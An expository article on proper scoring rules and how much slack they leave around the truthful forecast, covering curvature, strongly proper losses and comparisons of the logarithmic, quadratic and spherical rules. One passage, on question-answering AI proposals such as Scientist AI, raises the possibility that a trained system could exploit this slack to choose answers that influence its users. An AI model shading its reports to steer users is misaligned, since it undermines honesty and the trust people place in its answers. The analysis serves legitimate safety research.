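# How much reporting slack proper scoring rules leave near the truthful forecast

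## Scoring rules, truthful reports and the question of slack

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. A forecaster, which can be a person, a weather model or a neural network, gives a probability for an event that either happens or does not, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Once the outcome is known, the formula combines it with the forecast probability to produce a number. Most recent authors write that number as a loss, so lower is better.

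Scoring rules began in meteorology as a way to evaluate forecasts. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), economists now use them to draw out people's beliefs, and the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use them to grade forecasts. Statisticians also fit models by choosing the one with the lowest average loss on a dataset. When the loss is the logarithmic one described below, this is maximum likelihood.

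In the formulas below, q is the report, the probability the forecaster states. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The true probability is p, though "true probability" has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

A badly chosen scoring formula can change the forecasts people give. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, described this problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Forecasters often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to work out the weather, so they start "hedging" or "playing the system". To remove any reason to do this, Brier proposed a score based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

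Whether a formula has this virtue depends on its expected loss. Before the outcome arrives, a report of q carries two possible losses, one for each outcome. The expected loss weights them by their probabilities:

expected loss of q = p × (loss if the event happens) + (1 − p) × (loss if it does not).

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the truthful report, q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) presents this as a game against Nature in which the player quotes a distribution, Nature reveals a value, and the player suffers a penalty that depends on both. Under a strictly proper rule, a player who wants the smallest expected penalty has to quote what they believe.

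Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the general idea of proper scoring rules at least to Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956.

### The three standard rules

The literature mostly uses three strictly proper rules. Each can be written in terms of r, the reported probability of the actual outcome, which is q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. The table shows each rule as a loss, with its value for a report of 0.7.

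| Rule | Loss | Event happens | Event does not happen | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −ln r | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0 to infinity |
| Quadratic (Brier) | (q − y)² | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0 to 1 |
| Spherical | 1 − r / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0.081 | 0.606 | 0 to 1 |

The report can be drawn as an arrow in the plane with coordinates (q, 1 − q). The square root in the spherical rule is the arrow's length, and dividing by it leaves only the arrow's direction. The true probabilities (p, 1 − p) make a second arrow. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that the expected spherical score, in its reward form, is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the best report points the same way as the true probabilities. Since the coordinates of each arrow add up to 1, the two arrows are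 then identical, and q equals p.

The sources give these formulas in other forms. Gneiting and Raftery write all three as rewards to maximise. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the quadratic loss in the table. These differences don't affect which report is best. *On a Reliable Peer-Review Process* (2012) includes a short lemma showing that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when multiplied by a positive number or when a constant is added. (Turning a reward into a loss also flips the sign, so "maximise" becomes "minimise".) The differences do change the numerical size of a loss, which will matter for measuring slack.

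### Why the quadratic rule favours the truth and absolute error does not

For the quadratic rule the proof takes two lines of calculus. The loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). This is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and positive when q is above p. The expected loss therefore falls until the report reaches the true probability and rises afterwards, so only the truthful report minimizes it.

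With p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a truthful report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 1. The same method works for the logarithmic rule, where the derivative is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The denominator is positive for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative's sign again depends only on whether q is above or below p.

Absolute error, |q − y|, is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q, which is a straight line in q. If p is above one half, the line slopes downwards and the best report is 1, and if p is below one half, the best report is 0. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1. The teaching notebook *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets this result as an exercise, alongside the proofs for the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

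The zero-one score, one of Gneiting and Raftery's examples, falls between these two cases. As a loss, it is 0 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and 1 if it does not. When p is 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have an expected loss of 0.3. The rule is proper because no report beats the truthful one, but it is not strictly proper because nearly half of all possible reports tie with the truthful one.

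The zero-one score shows how weak an incentive can be while still counting as proper. Strict properness rules out exact ties with the truthful report, but it sets no minimum on how much worse other reports must be. A rule under which they were worse by a millionth would still be strictly proper.

### What "true probability" can mean

All the results so far hold for any p, whatever p represents. The same mathematics therefore serves several purposes.

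In one reading, p is the forecaster's own belief, as in Dawid and Musio's game and in economists' experiments on eliciting beliefs. Truthfulness then means sincerely reporting that belief.

We can also read p as a frequency, either in a set of records or in the process that produced them. Waghmare and Ziegel do this by reinterpreting the symbols in the same inequality, so that the distribution of the data replaces the belief and a statistical model replaces the forecaster. Under a strictly proper rule, the model then has the best expected score only when it matches the distribution of the data, whether or not anyone believes the model.

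In the third reading, p is a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a stated starting assumption (the prior) with the data. It need not match anyone's belief or the frequency.

The frequency in the data, a Bayesian posterior and a forecaster's belief can all differ. Suppose a weather station has records of ten days much like tomorrow, and it rained on three. The frequency in the data is 0.30. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible chance of rain as equally plausible gets a posterior probability of (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.33. The duty forecaster, who has looked at the sky and distrusts the records, believes the chance of rain is 0.50.

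If she reports 0.50, she reports her belief truthfully. Her expected quadratic loss, calculated from the frequency in the records, is 0.25, whereas a report of 0.30 would have had an expected loss of 0.21. She could improve her score on those records by reporting 0.30 while still believing 0.50, which would be insincere but more accurate by the frequency standard. Strict properness does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that reporting 0.50 is best according to her own belief, which may be inaccurate.

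The notebook *Proper Scoring Rules* draws the same distinction with two invented forecasters, Alice and Babur. In its exercise on accuracy, both report what they believe, but Alice has the right probability and Babur has a wrong one, so Alice ends up with the lower loss in the long run. In its exercise on honesty, Babur is tempted to report something other than his belief. A proper scoring rule gives him a reason to report his real belief in the second exercise, but no scoring rule can provide the better information he needs in the first.

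Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for AI predictors in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They treat the posterior that follows from a prior and a fixed dataset as separate from the unknown distribution that generated the data. They define an honest predictor as one that approximates the posterior, and they accept that the posterior can itself be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or a model class that does not fit the world. Their predictor could be honest in this sense and still be wrong about the rain. It also approximates the posterior only as closely as its computing budget allows.

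A claim that a forecaster is "close to the truth" is incomplete unless it specifies whether "the truth" means a frequency, a posterior or the forecaster's belief. An experimenter can count a frequency and calculate a posterior from a stated prior. A belief is harder to measure, because the usual way to learn it is to ask the forecaster, and the answer is the same report that is being evaluated.

### How much room the truthful report has around it

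Brier's own example shows that a score can have a unique best forecast and still penalize a nearby one only slightly. He listed ten forecasts of rain or no rain, for occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who had to give the same probability every time would have done best with 0.3, which scores 0.42 on Brier's scale of 0 (best) to 2. Using a long-term average of 0.2 would have scored 0.44. Brier offered this comparison as evidence that the score rewards forecasters for noticing an unusually wet spell, but the reward is only 0.02. The ten forecasts he listed, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19, so telling the occasions apart improved the score by more than ten times as much as getting the overall rate right.

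A forecaster in this position who said 0.2 instead of 0.3 would be wrong by ten percentage points and would barely notice it in the score. The amount at stake is the excess loss: the expected loss of the report q minus the expected loss of the truthful report p. (For a proper rule this gap is a Bregman divergence, a quantity from convex geometry.) For the quadratic rule, subtracting p(1 − p), the expected loss of a truthful report, from the expression above leaves

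excess loss = (q − p)².

Slack is the range of reports whose excess loss does not exceed a stated tolerance. If the tolerance is t, the slack under the quadratic rule runs from p − √t to p + √t, cut off at 0 and 1. If p = 0.7 and the tolerance is 0.01, which is one hundredth of the largest possible loss, every report from 0.6 to 0.8 is within tolerance. Cutting the tolerance a hundredfold, to 0.0001, narrows the range only tenfold, to between 0.69 and 0.71.

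The source of the tolerance varies. A person may round to the nearest ten per cent because a finer judgement is not worth the effort. A training run stops before the loss reaches its minimum. A forecaster may also have a side incentive, which is a benefit from the report itself apart from its score. The tolerance is then the amount of score the forecaster would give up for that benefit.

The allowed deviation also depends on the scale of the loss. On Brier's original scale, every loss is twice as large as the quadratic loss in the table, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a deviation of only about 0.07 in either direction, rather than 0.10. The incentive looks stronger only because the losses are doubled. Comparing rules means little until their losses are on a common scale, such as money paid or a fixed stake.

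Even with the scale settled, the choice of rule may still matter. Every strictly proper rule gives the truthful forecast the best expected score, but the rules can differ in how they score other reports. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Since real forecasters are imperfect, much of a rule's practical effect depends on how it scores reports that are nearly right. How wide is the range of nearly best reports, and does it change with the rule?

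Some proposals for AI systems that only answer questions depend on this. They rely on training to leave only one correct answer per question, so that the system has no choice of answers through which to influence its users. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes one such system, Scientist AI, makes this argument for the global optimum of training and acknowledges that a real trained network will not be at that optimum.

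## Why small deviations cost so little

Under the quadratic rule, a report that is off by 0.02 has an excess loss of 0.02², or 0.0004. The logarithmic rule has no square in its formula, but its excess loss behaves in much the same way near the truth. So does the excess loss of every other strictly proper rule for a yes/no event, apart from exceptions at particular probabilities. This happens because a convex function underlies each of these rules.

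### The curve behind a rule

For a fixed report q, the expected loss is p times the loss if the event happens plus (1 − p) times the loss if it doesn't, where p is the true probability. Its graph against p is therefore a straight line, and each report has its own line.

Now let H(p) be the expected loss of the truthful report. Even a forecaster who knows p exactly cannot avoid this loss, because the outcome is uncertain. For the quadratic rule H(p) is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7. For the logarithmic rule it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the Shannon entropy, which is 0.611 at p = 0.7. (The unit is the nat, the unit of logarithmic loss with natural logarithms.)

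The line for report q meets the curve H at p = q, because there the report is truthful. It never goes below H, because under a proper rule no report beats the truthful one. If H is smooth, a line that touches it without crossing must be its tangent. This gives

expected loss of q = H(q) + H′(q)(p − q).

The excess loss is the vertical gap at p between this tangent and the curve. Most authors turn the picture upside down by writing G for −H, which makes the curve convex:

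excess loss = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q).

This gap between a convex function and its tangent is called a Bregman divergence. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = p² − p and the gap is (q − p)². For the logarithmic rule, the gap is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Conversely, any smooth concave H gives a proper rule in which the loss is H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) if the event happens and H(q) − qH′(q) if it does not. With H(q) = q(1 − q), the two losses are (1 − q)² and q², which is the quadratic rule again. Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the first general characterisation of this kind, for finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version, which they name after McCarthy and Savage, and a more general theorem. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. Their one technical condition is that the losses be finite,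 except that the loss may be infinite when an outcome occurs that the report gave probability zero.

Choosing a strictly proper rule therefore amounts to choosing a strictly convex function, and the slack depends only on that function's shape. The excess loss can change when the report and the true probability are swapped. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 0.72 when the truth is 0.70 raises the expected loss by 0.000978 nats, and reporting 0.70 when the truth is 0.72 raises it by 0.000965. Savage showed in 1971 that for two outcomes a symmetric excess loss must be a multiple of (q − p)², so the quadratic rule is the only proper rule with this symmetry, up to scale.

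### Half the curvature times the squared deviation

The two logarithmic costs are nearly equal because, close to the truth, every smooth convex function looks like a parabola. Write w for the curvature, the second derivative of G. Subtracting the tangent removes the constant and linear parts of G, and what is left is

excess loss ≈ ½ w(p)(q − p)².

Near the truthful report, the expected loss has no linear term in q − p. Such a term would change sign at the truth, so a small enough move in one direction would give a lower expected loss than the truthful report, and the rule would not be proper.

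Suppose the true probability is 0.70 and the forecaster reports 0.72 under the quadratic rule. If the event happens, the loss falls from 0.0900 to 0.0784, a decrease of 0.0116. If it does not, the loss rises from 0.4900 to 0.5184, an increase of 0.0284. The increase is about 2.4 times the decrease, but the event is about 2.3 times as likely to happen as not, so the two nearly cancel in expectation. Weighted by probability, the decrease is 0.00812 and the increase is 0.00852. The expected loss therefore rises by 0.0004, about one five-hundredth of the unavoidable expected loss of 0.21.

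The logarithmic rule gives 0.00098 nats against an unavoidable 0.611, or one part in six hundred. Larger deviations from the same truth look like this:

| Report when p = 0.70 | Deviation | Quadratic excess loss | Logarithmic excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00024 |
| 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.00098 |
| 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0173 |

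Doubling the deviation exactly quadruples the loss in expected score under the quadratic rule and slightly more than quadruples it under the logarithmic rule, whose curvature increases as the report moves from 0.70 towards 1. Each additional percentage point of deviation therefore adds more loss than the one before. Under the quadratic rule, the first point lowers the expected score by 0.0001 and the eighth lowers it by a further 0.0015, fifteen times as much.

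Solving for the deviation gives the slack at a small tolerance t:

|q − p| ≈ √(2t / w(p)).

Under the quadratic rule, cutting the tolerance a hundredfold narrowed the range only tenfold, because the range scales with the square root of the tolerance. The same holds for any smooth rule with positive curvature at p. Under the logarithmic rule at p = 0.7, a tolerance of 0.01 nats allows a deviation of about 0.065, and a tolerance of 0.0001 nats allows about 0.0065. Each further decimal place of accuracy in the report requires an excess loss one hundred times smaller. This matters for trained models because training never brings the excess loss to exactly zero.

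### The logarithmic rule with many outcomes

Many forecasts cover more than two outcomes. For these the excess logarithmic loss is still the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now a sum of p ln(p/q) over all the outcomes. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on how wrong the forecast can be:

largest error in the probability of any event ≤ √(excess loss / 2).

An "event" here is any set of outcomes, such as "the winner comes from one of these five countries". If the excess loss is 0.01 nats, no event's probability can be off by more than about 7 percentage points. At 0.0001 nats the limit is 0.7 points. These limits hold for any number of outcomes. For the report of 0.72, the inequality gives a limit of 0.022 when the actual error is 0.020, so it is fairly tight there. Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, derive a bound for two outcomes directly from the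 logarithmic rule's convex function. For small losses, their bound also grows with the square root of the loss, but it is about 1.4 times as large.

By Pinsker's inequality, a low excess loss guarantees a small error, but the converse is false. For example, a forecaster who gives probability zero to an event that happens one time in a thousand is off by only 0.001 but has an infinite expected logarithmic loss. A lower excess loss also doesn't always mean a smaller error. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1985 result by Nau implying that no proper rule ranks density forecasts exactly by this kind of distance from the truth.

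### Whether a cleverer rule could have a sharp minimum

A minimum can be sharp rather than flat, as it is for the function |x| at zero. If the expected loss had this V shape around the truthful forecast, every small deviation would raise the loss in proportion to the deviation's size, and slack would shrink in proportion to the tolerance.

Taking the square root of the quadratic loss gives the absolute error, |q − y|, which is not a proper rule. The square root applies to each outcome's loss before averaging, so it moves the minimum of the expected loss instead of sharpening it into a V.

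Breaking a scoring rule down into simple decisions shows why other constructions fail. Schervish described such a representation for binary rules in 1989. Suppose a fruit grower uses the forecast to decide whether to cover the crop against frost. Frost does damage of 1 to an uncovered crop, and covering it costs t. The grower should cover the crop if the probability of frost, p, is above t. The wrong decision raises the expected cost by |p − t|, the difference between the expected damage to an uncovered crop and the cost of covering it.

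Now imagine many growers with different values of t, all following the same forecast, and charge the forecaster a weighted sum of their costs. If t is spread evenly from 0 to 1 with weight 2, the sum is the quadratic loss plus a term that depends only on whether there was frost. Other weightings give other proper rules. The weight at t is simply the curvature w(t), and

excess loss = the integral of |p − t| w(t) over thresholds t between q and p.

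Growers with thresholds outside that interval make the same choice whether they hear the truth or the report, so they add nothing to the loss. When the truth is 0.70 and the report is 0.72, the report misleads only growers whose covers cost between 0.70 and 0.72. They cover when they should not, wasting 0.01 on average. Multiplying the interval's width of 0.02 by the weight of 2 and the average waste of 0.01 gives a total loss of 0.0004. Halving the deviation halves both the range of growers misled and their average loss, so the total falls to a quarter.

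*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of decomposition to evaluate forecasts for users whose aims the forecaster does not know. It starts with rules for which H is made of straight segments. Each corner of H corresponds to one threshold, and its weight is proportional to the drop in slope there. These rules can approximate any bounded proper rule, so the decomposition extends to all bounded proper rules.

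A corner adds excess loss only when its threshold lies between the truth and the report. This limits even a corner's effect on small deviations, though it seems the best candidate for a sharp minimum because it puts a lump of weight on a single threshold. Bao and Takatsu construct a strictly proper rule with a corner by adding 1/3 to the quadratic loss whenever the report and the outcome are on opposite sides of one half. If the truth is 0.51 and the report is 0.49, the excess loss is 0.0071 instead of 0.0004, almost eighteen times as large. But when the truth is exactly 0.50, reporting 0.52 still gives an excess loss of only 0.0004, because the threshold t is then at p itself, where |p − t| is zero and both decisions are equally good. When the truth is 0.51, a deviation of less than 0.01 never reaches the corner, so the excess loss is again the square of the deviation.

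The same reasoning applies to any number of corners. The excess loss is at most the deviation multiplied by the total weight of the thresholds between p and q, excluding p itself. As q approaches p, that weight goes to zero, so the excess loss shrinks faster than the deviation under any binary proper rule with finite weight near p.

The accumulated weight is an increasing function, so by a standard theorem the weight has a finite density w(p) at every p outside a set of total length zero. Wherever this density exists, the excess loss is ½ w(p)(q − p)² to leading order, or of smaller order than (q − p)² if w(p) is zero.

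The condition about finite weight can fail when p is exactly 0 or 1. The logarithmic rule has infinite total weight close to certainty, and reporting 0.02 for an impossible event adds 0.0202 nats to the loss, almost exactly the size of the deviation. The exponential loss, which the machine-learning algorithm AdaBoost minimises, is steeper still. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) gives a form of it for probabilities, in which reporting 0.01 for an impossible event adds about 0.1 to the loss. The minimum can be sharp at 0 or 1 because the report can err in only one direction, so the argument that a slope would favour one side no longer applies.

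Between 0 and 1, a designer can still make the excess loss rise faster than a parabola near a few chosen points. For example, the weight at t can be proportional to 1/√|t − ½|, which rises without limit near one half but has a finite total. When the truth is 0.50, the excess loss then grows as the deviation to the power 1.5. If the total weight equals the quadratic rule's, a report of 0.52 has an excess loss of 0.0013, about three times the quadratic rule's. Because the total is fixed, the incentive is weaker farther from one half. When the truth is 0.90 and the report is 0.92, the excess loss is only about 0.0002, roughly half the quadratic rule's.

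That trade-off is general. A rule's total weight across thresholds equals the range of its possible losses when the event happens plus the range when it does not. The quadratic rule has a range of 1 in each case and a weight of 2 at every threshold. Any other rule with the same ranges must also average 2, so it can have more curvature at some probabilities only by having less at others. Putting the extra curvature where it helps requires knowing roughly where p is before the forecaster reports.

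### Strongly proper losses and the square-root limit

Strict properness sets no minimum on the cost of a deviation. Agarwal defined a stronger property that does. A loss is strongly proper with constant λ if, for every p and every q,

excess loss ≥ (λ/2)(q − p)².

For a smooth rule whose losses meet the finiteness condition, this is the same as requiring the curvature to be at least λ everywhere. Agarwal's constants are 4 for the logarithmic rule, 2 for the quadratic and 1 for the spherical. With a tolerance of 0.01, the deviation is therefore at most 0.071, 0.100 and 0.141 respectively. The logarithmic constant gives the two-outcome case of Pinsker's inequality. These limits are worst cases over all p, so the slack at a particular probability may be narrower.

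Agarwal introduced the property to find out how well a model trained to estimate probabilities would rank things, for example by putting fraudulent payments above honest ones. She measured ranking error by how much more often than necessary the model scores a random positive example below a random negative one. Her bound on that error is a constant times the square root of the average excess loss, divided by the square root of λ. Halving this bound therefore requires cutting the average excess loss to a quarter.

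An average over many questions, such as the one in this bound, can be low even if the forecaster deviates greatly on one of them, though not if they deviate greatly on many. Suppose a forecaster answers 10,000 questions with an average quadratic excess loss of 0.0001, for a total of 1. All of that loss could come from a single question, if the forecaster reports 1 for an impossible event and tells the truth on the other 9,999. It could also come from deviations of 0.1 on 100 questions or of 0.01 on all 10,000. The deviations in these three cases sum to 1, 10 and 100, respectively. A given total excess loss allows the most total deviation when it is spread evenly over all the questions.

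Some strictly proper rules are not strongly proper, because their curvature falls to zero somewhere. Bao and Takatsu discuss a family that generalises the spherical rule by replacing the power 2 in its length formula with another power. At a power of 2.5, the curvature vanishes at 0 and 1. With the largest possible loss set at 1, reporting 0.02 for an impossible event raises the loss by about 0.00004, at most a tenth of the increase under the quadratic rule. The truthful report is still the unique best one, but the rule leaves more slack around it near 0 and 1.

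Bao and Takatsu study guarantees of the form "if the excess loss is at most t, the report is within a certain distance of the truth". A guarantee whose distance goes to zero with t exists exactly when the rule is strictly proper. For a broad class of rules, they prove that this distance cannot shrink faster than the square root of t. Strongly proper rules already achieve this rate, so rules in that broad class that are not strongly proper cannot improve on it.

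The theorem assumes that G is continuous and strictly convex, and that at least one of two further conditions holds. The first is that the rule is strongly proper. The second uses the smallest gap between the average of G at two forecasts and G at their midpoint, taken over all pairs of forecasts at least r apart. This gap measures how convex G is at its flattest. Divided by r², it must vary continuously for small r and approach a limit as r goes to zero. Neither condition requires G to be differentiable, and the rule with a corner at one half satisfies the second.

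The limit applies to a guarantee that covers every possible truth at once. A rule can still be sharper at one particular truth, as the logarithmic rule is at p = 0 and the peaked rule is at one half, but a universal guarantee must also hold at ordinary probabilities, where the excess loss is second order. For yes/no events, the threshold argument gives the same limit without either extra condition. The simple picture of growers and thresholds is not available with more than two outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more outcomes, no family of basic rules with a finite number of parameters can generate all the proper ones. Bao and Takatsu's theorem, however, holds for any finite number of outcomes.

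### Multiplying a rule by a constant

Multiplying every loss by 4 multiplies G, its curvature and every excess loss by 4. The ranking of reports stays the same, and the excess loss still grows as the square of the deviation. If the tolerance is a fixed amount, such as one cent, the slack halves, because √4 is 2. Making the slack ten times narrower requires a multiplier of 100.

If the tolerance is a fixed fraction of the possible loss, it grows with the losses, so the slack stays the same. A forecaster who ignores any loss below one per cent of the stake can deviate equally far from the truthful forecast whether the stake is a dollar or a thousand dollars.

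The raw constants in Agarwal's list can be misleading. The list includes the quadratic rule twice, with constants of 2 and 8. The second version writes outcomes and predictions on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every difference and quadruples every squared difference. The logarithmic rule has a constant of 4, so whether the quadratic rule looks weaker or stronger than the logarithmic one depends on the version.

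## The logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules compared

Agarwal's constants give only the lowest curvature of each rule. The quadratic rule has the same curvature everywhere. The logarithmic rule is least curved, and so leaves the most slack, at a forecast of one half, while the spherical rule does so at forecasts of 0 and 1.

### Deriving the curvatures

The curvature w(p) is the second derivative of G, the truthful report's expected loss with its sign reversed. For the logarithmic rule, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Its first derivative is ln(p / (1 − p)), and its second is

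w(p) = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p(1 − p)).

For the quadratic rule, G(p) = p² − p, so the first derivative is 2p − 1 and the second is 2.

The spherical rule takes more work. Let s = √(p² + (1 − p)²), the length of the arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p). A truthful forecaster has an expected loss of 1 − s, so G(p) = s − 1. The first derivative is (2p − 1)/s and the second is (2s² − (2p − 1)²)/s³. Multiplying out the squares shows that the numerator is always 1, which leaves

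w(p) = 1/s³ = 1 / (p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2).

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, lists the same three expressions under the name "penalty". He suggests that the spherical rule, whose curvature is highest in the middle, might suit finely balanced questions such as whether a coin is slightly biased.

At p = 0.5 the curvatures are 4 for the logarithmic rule, 2 for the quadratic and 2.83 for the spherical. At p = 0.99 they are 101, 2 and 1.03. The logarithmic rule has the highest curvature at every probability in these units, but rescaling the rules could change that ranking. Comparisons within a single rule don't depend on the units. Under the logarithmic rule, a small deviation lowers the expected score about 25 times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5. Under the quadratic rule it lowers the score equally at both probabilities, and under the spherical rule it lowers the score a little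 over a third as much at 0.99 as at 0.5.

### A common scale

To compare the rules, we have to put them on a common scale. We can't do this by setting the largest possible loss to 1, because the logarithmic loss has no maximum. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, studied how risk aversion distorts reports. He scaled each rule so that a report giving every answer the same probability scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 1. He considered this the natural choice because perfect knowledge then gets the same score under every rule, and so does ignorance.

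Bickel writes scores as rewards. Written as losses, his scale gives 1 to a fifty-fifty report and 0 to certainty in the right answer, and the excess losses are the same either way. A fifty-fifty report has a logarithmic loss of 0.693, a quadratic loss of 0.25 and a spherical loss of 0.293, so the multipliers are 1.44, 4 and 3.41. (Bickel's own multiplier for the quadratic rule is 2, because his version, like Brier's original, already doubles every excess loss.)

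The table gives the curvature on this scale, with the slack, √(2t / w), in brackets for a tolerance t of 0.001. This tolerance is one thousandth of the difference in score between a fifty-fifty report and a perfect one.

| True probability | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 (±0.019) | 8 (±0.016) | 9.7 (±0.014) |
| 0.9 | 16.0 (±0.011) | 8 (±0.016) | 4.6 (±0.021) |
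| 0.99 | 146 (±0.004) | 8 (±0.016) | 3.5 (±0.024) |

The logarithmic rule is now the flattest of the three at one half and by far the steepest near certainty. The spherical rule is the steepest for true probabilities between about 0.32 and 0.68. The quadratic rule is the steepest in two narrow bands, from about 0.24 to 0.32 and from about 0.68 to 0.76, and the logarithmic rule is the steepest below 0.24 and above 0.76.

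The formula assumes a small deviation with room on both sides, which is doubtful close to 1. Solving for the exact range of reports within tolerance gives these figures:

| True probability | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.481 to 0.519 | 0.484 to 0.516 | 0.486 to 0.514 |
| 0.9 | 0.888 to 0.911 | 0.884 to 0.916 | 0.880 to 0.921 |
| 0.99 | 0.986 to 0.993 | 0.974 to 1 | 0.967 to 1 |

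The formula is a good approximation except at the upper end of the bottom row. When the truth is 0.99, a report of 1 is within tolerance under the quadratic and spherical rules, with excess losses of 0.0004 and 0.0002, but has an infinite expected loss under the logarithmic rule.

The trade-off between thresholds holds on this scale too, because reporting one half for an event that is certain always has an excess loss of exactly 1. That loss is the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from one half to 1, and the logarithmic rule can have unlimited curvature near certainty because the factor (1 − t) is tiny there. Similarly, when frost is certain, the fruit grower gains almost nothing by covering the crop if the cover costs nearly as much as the frost damage.

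Bickel's scale is a convention, and he notes that his results on risk aversion do not hold for every possible scale. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) instead scales the Brier score in its plots so that its curvature matches the logarithmic rule's at one chosen probability. Matching the rules' curvatures at one half would remove the logarithmic rule's disadvantage there and increase its advantage near certainty.

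### Errors towards caution and towards confidence

The exact ranges for the logarithmic rule are lopsided. At 0.99 the forecaster can go 0.0042 below the truth but only 0.0033 above it. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that this holds in general. When two reports err by the same amount in opposite directions, the logarithmic rule gives the lower expected loss to the report nearer one half, and the spherical rule gives it to the more confident report. The quadratic rule treats them alike. (All three treat them alike when the truth is one half.)

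With a true probability of 0.9, for instance, a report of 0.95 has a normalised excess loss of 0.030 under the logarithmic rule, 0.010 under the quadratic rule and 0.0052 under the spherical rule. For a report of 0.85, the losses are 0.016, 0.010 and 0.0063 respectively. The rules differ because an overconfident report misleads growers whose thresholds lie nearer certainty, where the logarithmic rule puts more weight and the spherical rule less.

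For small deviations this lopsidedness is minor. It matters more for a forecaster who makes large errors and has some say over their direction.

### Rare events

Suppose a dam has a true chance of 1 in 10,000 of failing this year, and an engineer reports 1 in 100 million, understating the risk by a factor of 10,000. The report's excess loss is about 0.0008 nats under the logarithmic rule and about 0.00000001 under the quadratic rule.

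On Bickel's scale the logarithmic figure is 0.0012 and the quadratic one is 0.00000004, so the logarithmic incentive is about 30,000 times as strong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic rule to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones, and for that purpose it is clearly better than the quadratic rule. But 0.0012 is still a very small loss. The dam fails once in 10,000 times, and the engineer then loses an extra 9.2 nats, which adds 0.0009 nats to the expected loss. The rest of the time the lower report saves 0.0001 nats.

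With a tolerance of 0.001 on Bickel's scale, the engineer could report anything from about 1 in 28 million to about 1 in 1,000 under the logarithmic rule. The range would be zero to 1.6 per cent under the quadratic rule and zero to 2.4 per cent under the spherical rule.

These ranges also qualify Machete's finding, which compares errors of equal absolute size. People usually think of small risks in ratios. Reporting ten times the dam's true risk carries an expected penalty of 0.00067 nats, and reporting a tenth of it carries 0.00014, so the logarithmic rule penalizes understating the risk less than overstating it by the same factor.

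*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the quadratic rule (the Brier score) barely penalises forecasts that are far too low for extreme events, and that nobody should use it to choose between such forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts* states that under the Brier score, a forecast of zero does better on average than any forecast of more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.001, someone who calls it impossible gets a better expected score than someone who says 0.0021. Rescaling doesn't help, because even after multiplying the Brier score by about 500 to match the logarithmic rule's curvature at 0.001, the forecast of zero has an expected excess loss of only 0.0005, compared with infinity under the logarithmic rule. The true probability is still the unique best report, so the objection is to how the rule ranks wrong forecasts.

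Understating a small risk is hard to discourage. Lowering the report never increases the loss when the event doesn't happen, so understating a risk of probability p raises the expected loss by at most p times the extra loss when the event does happen. If a rule caps losses at 1, the incentive not to understate a risk of 1 in 10,000 is at most 0.0001. The logarithmic rule has no cap, but its loss grows so slowly that dividing the report by ten adds only 2.3 nats if the event happens.

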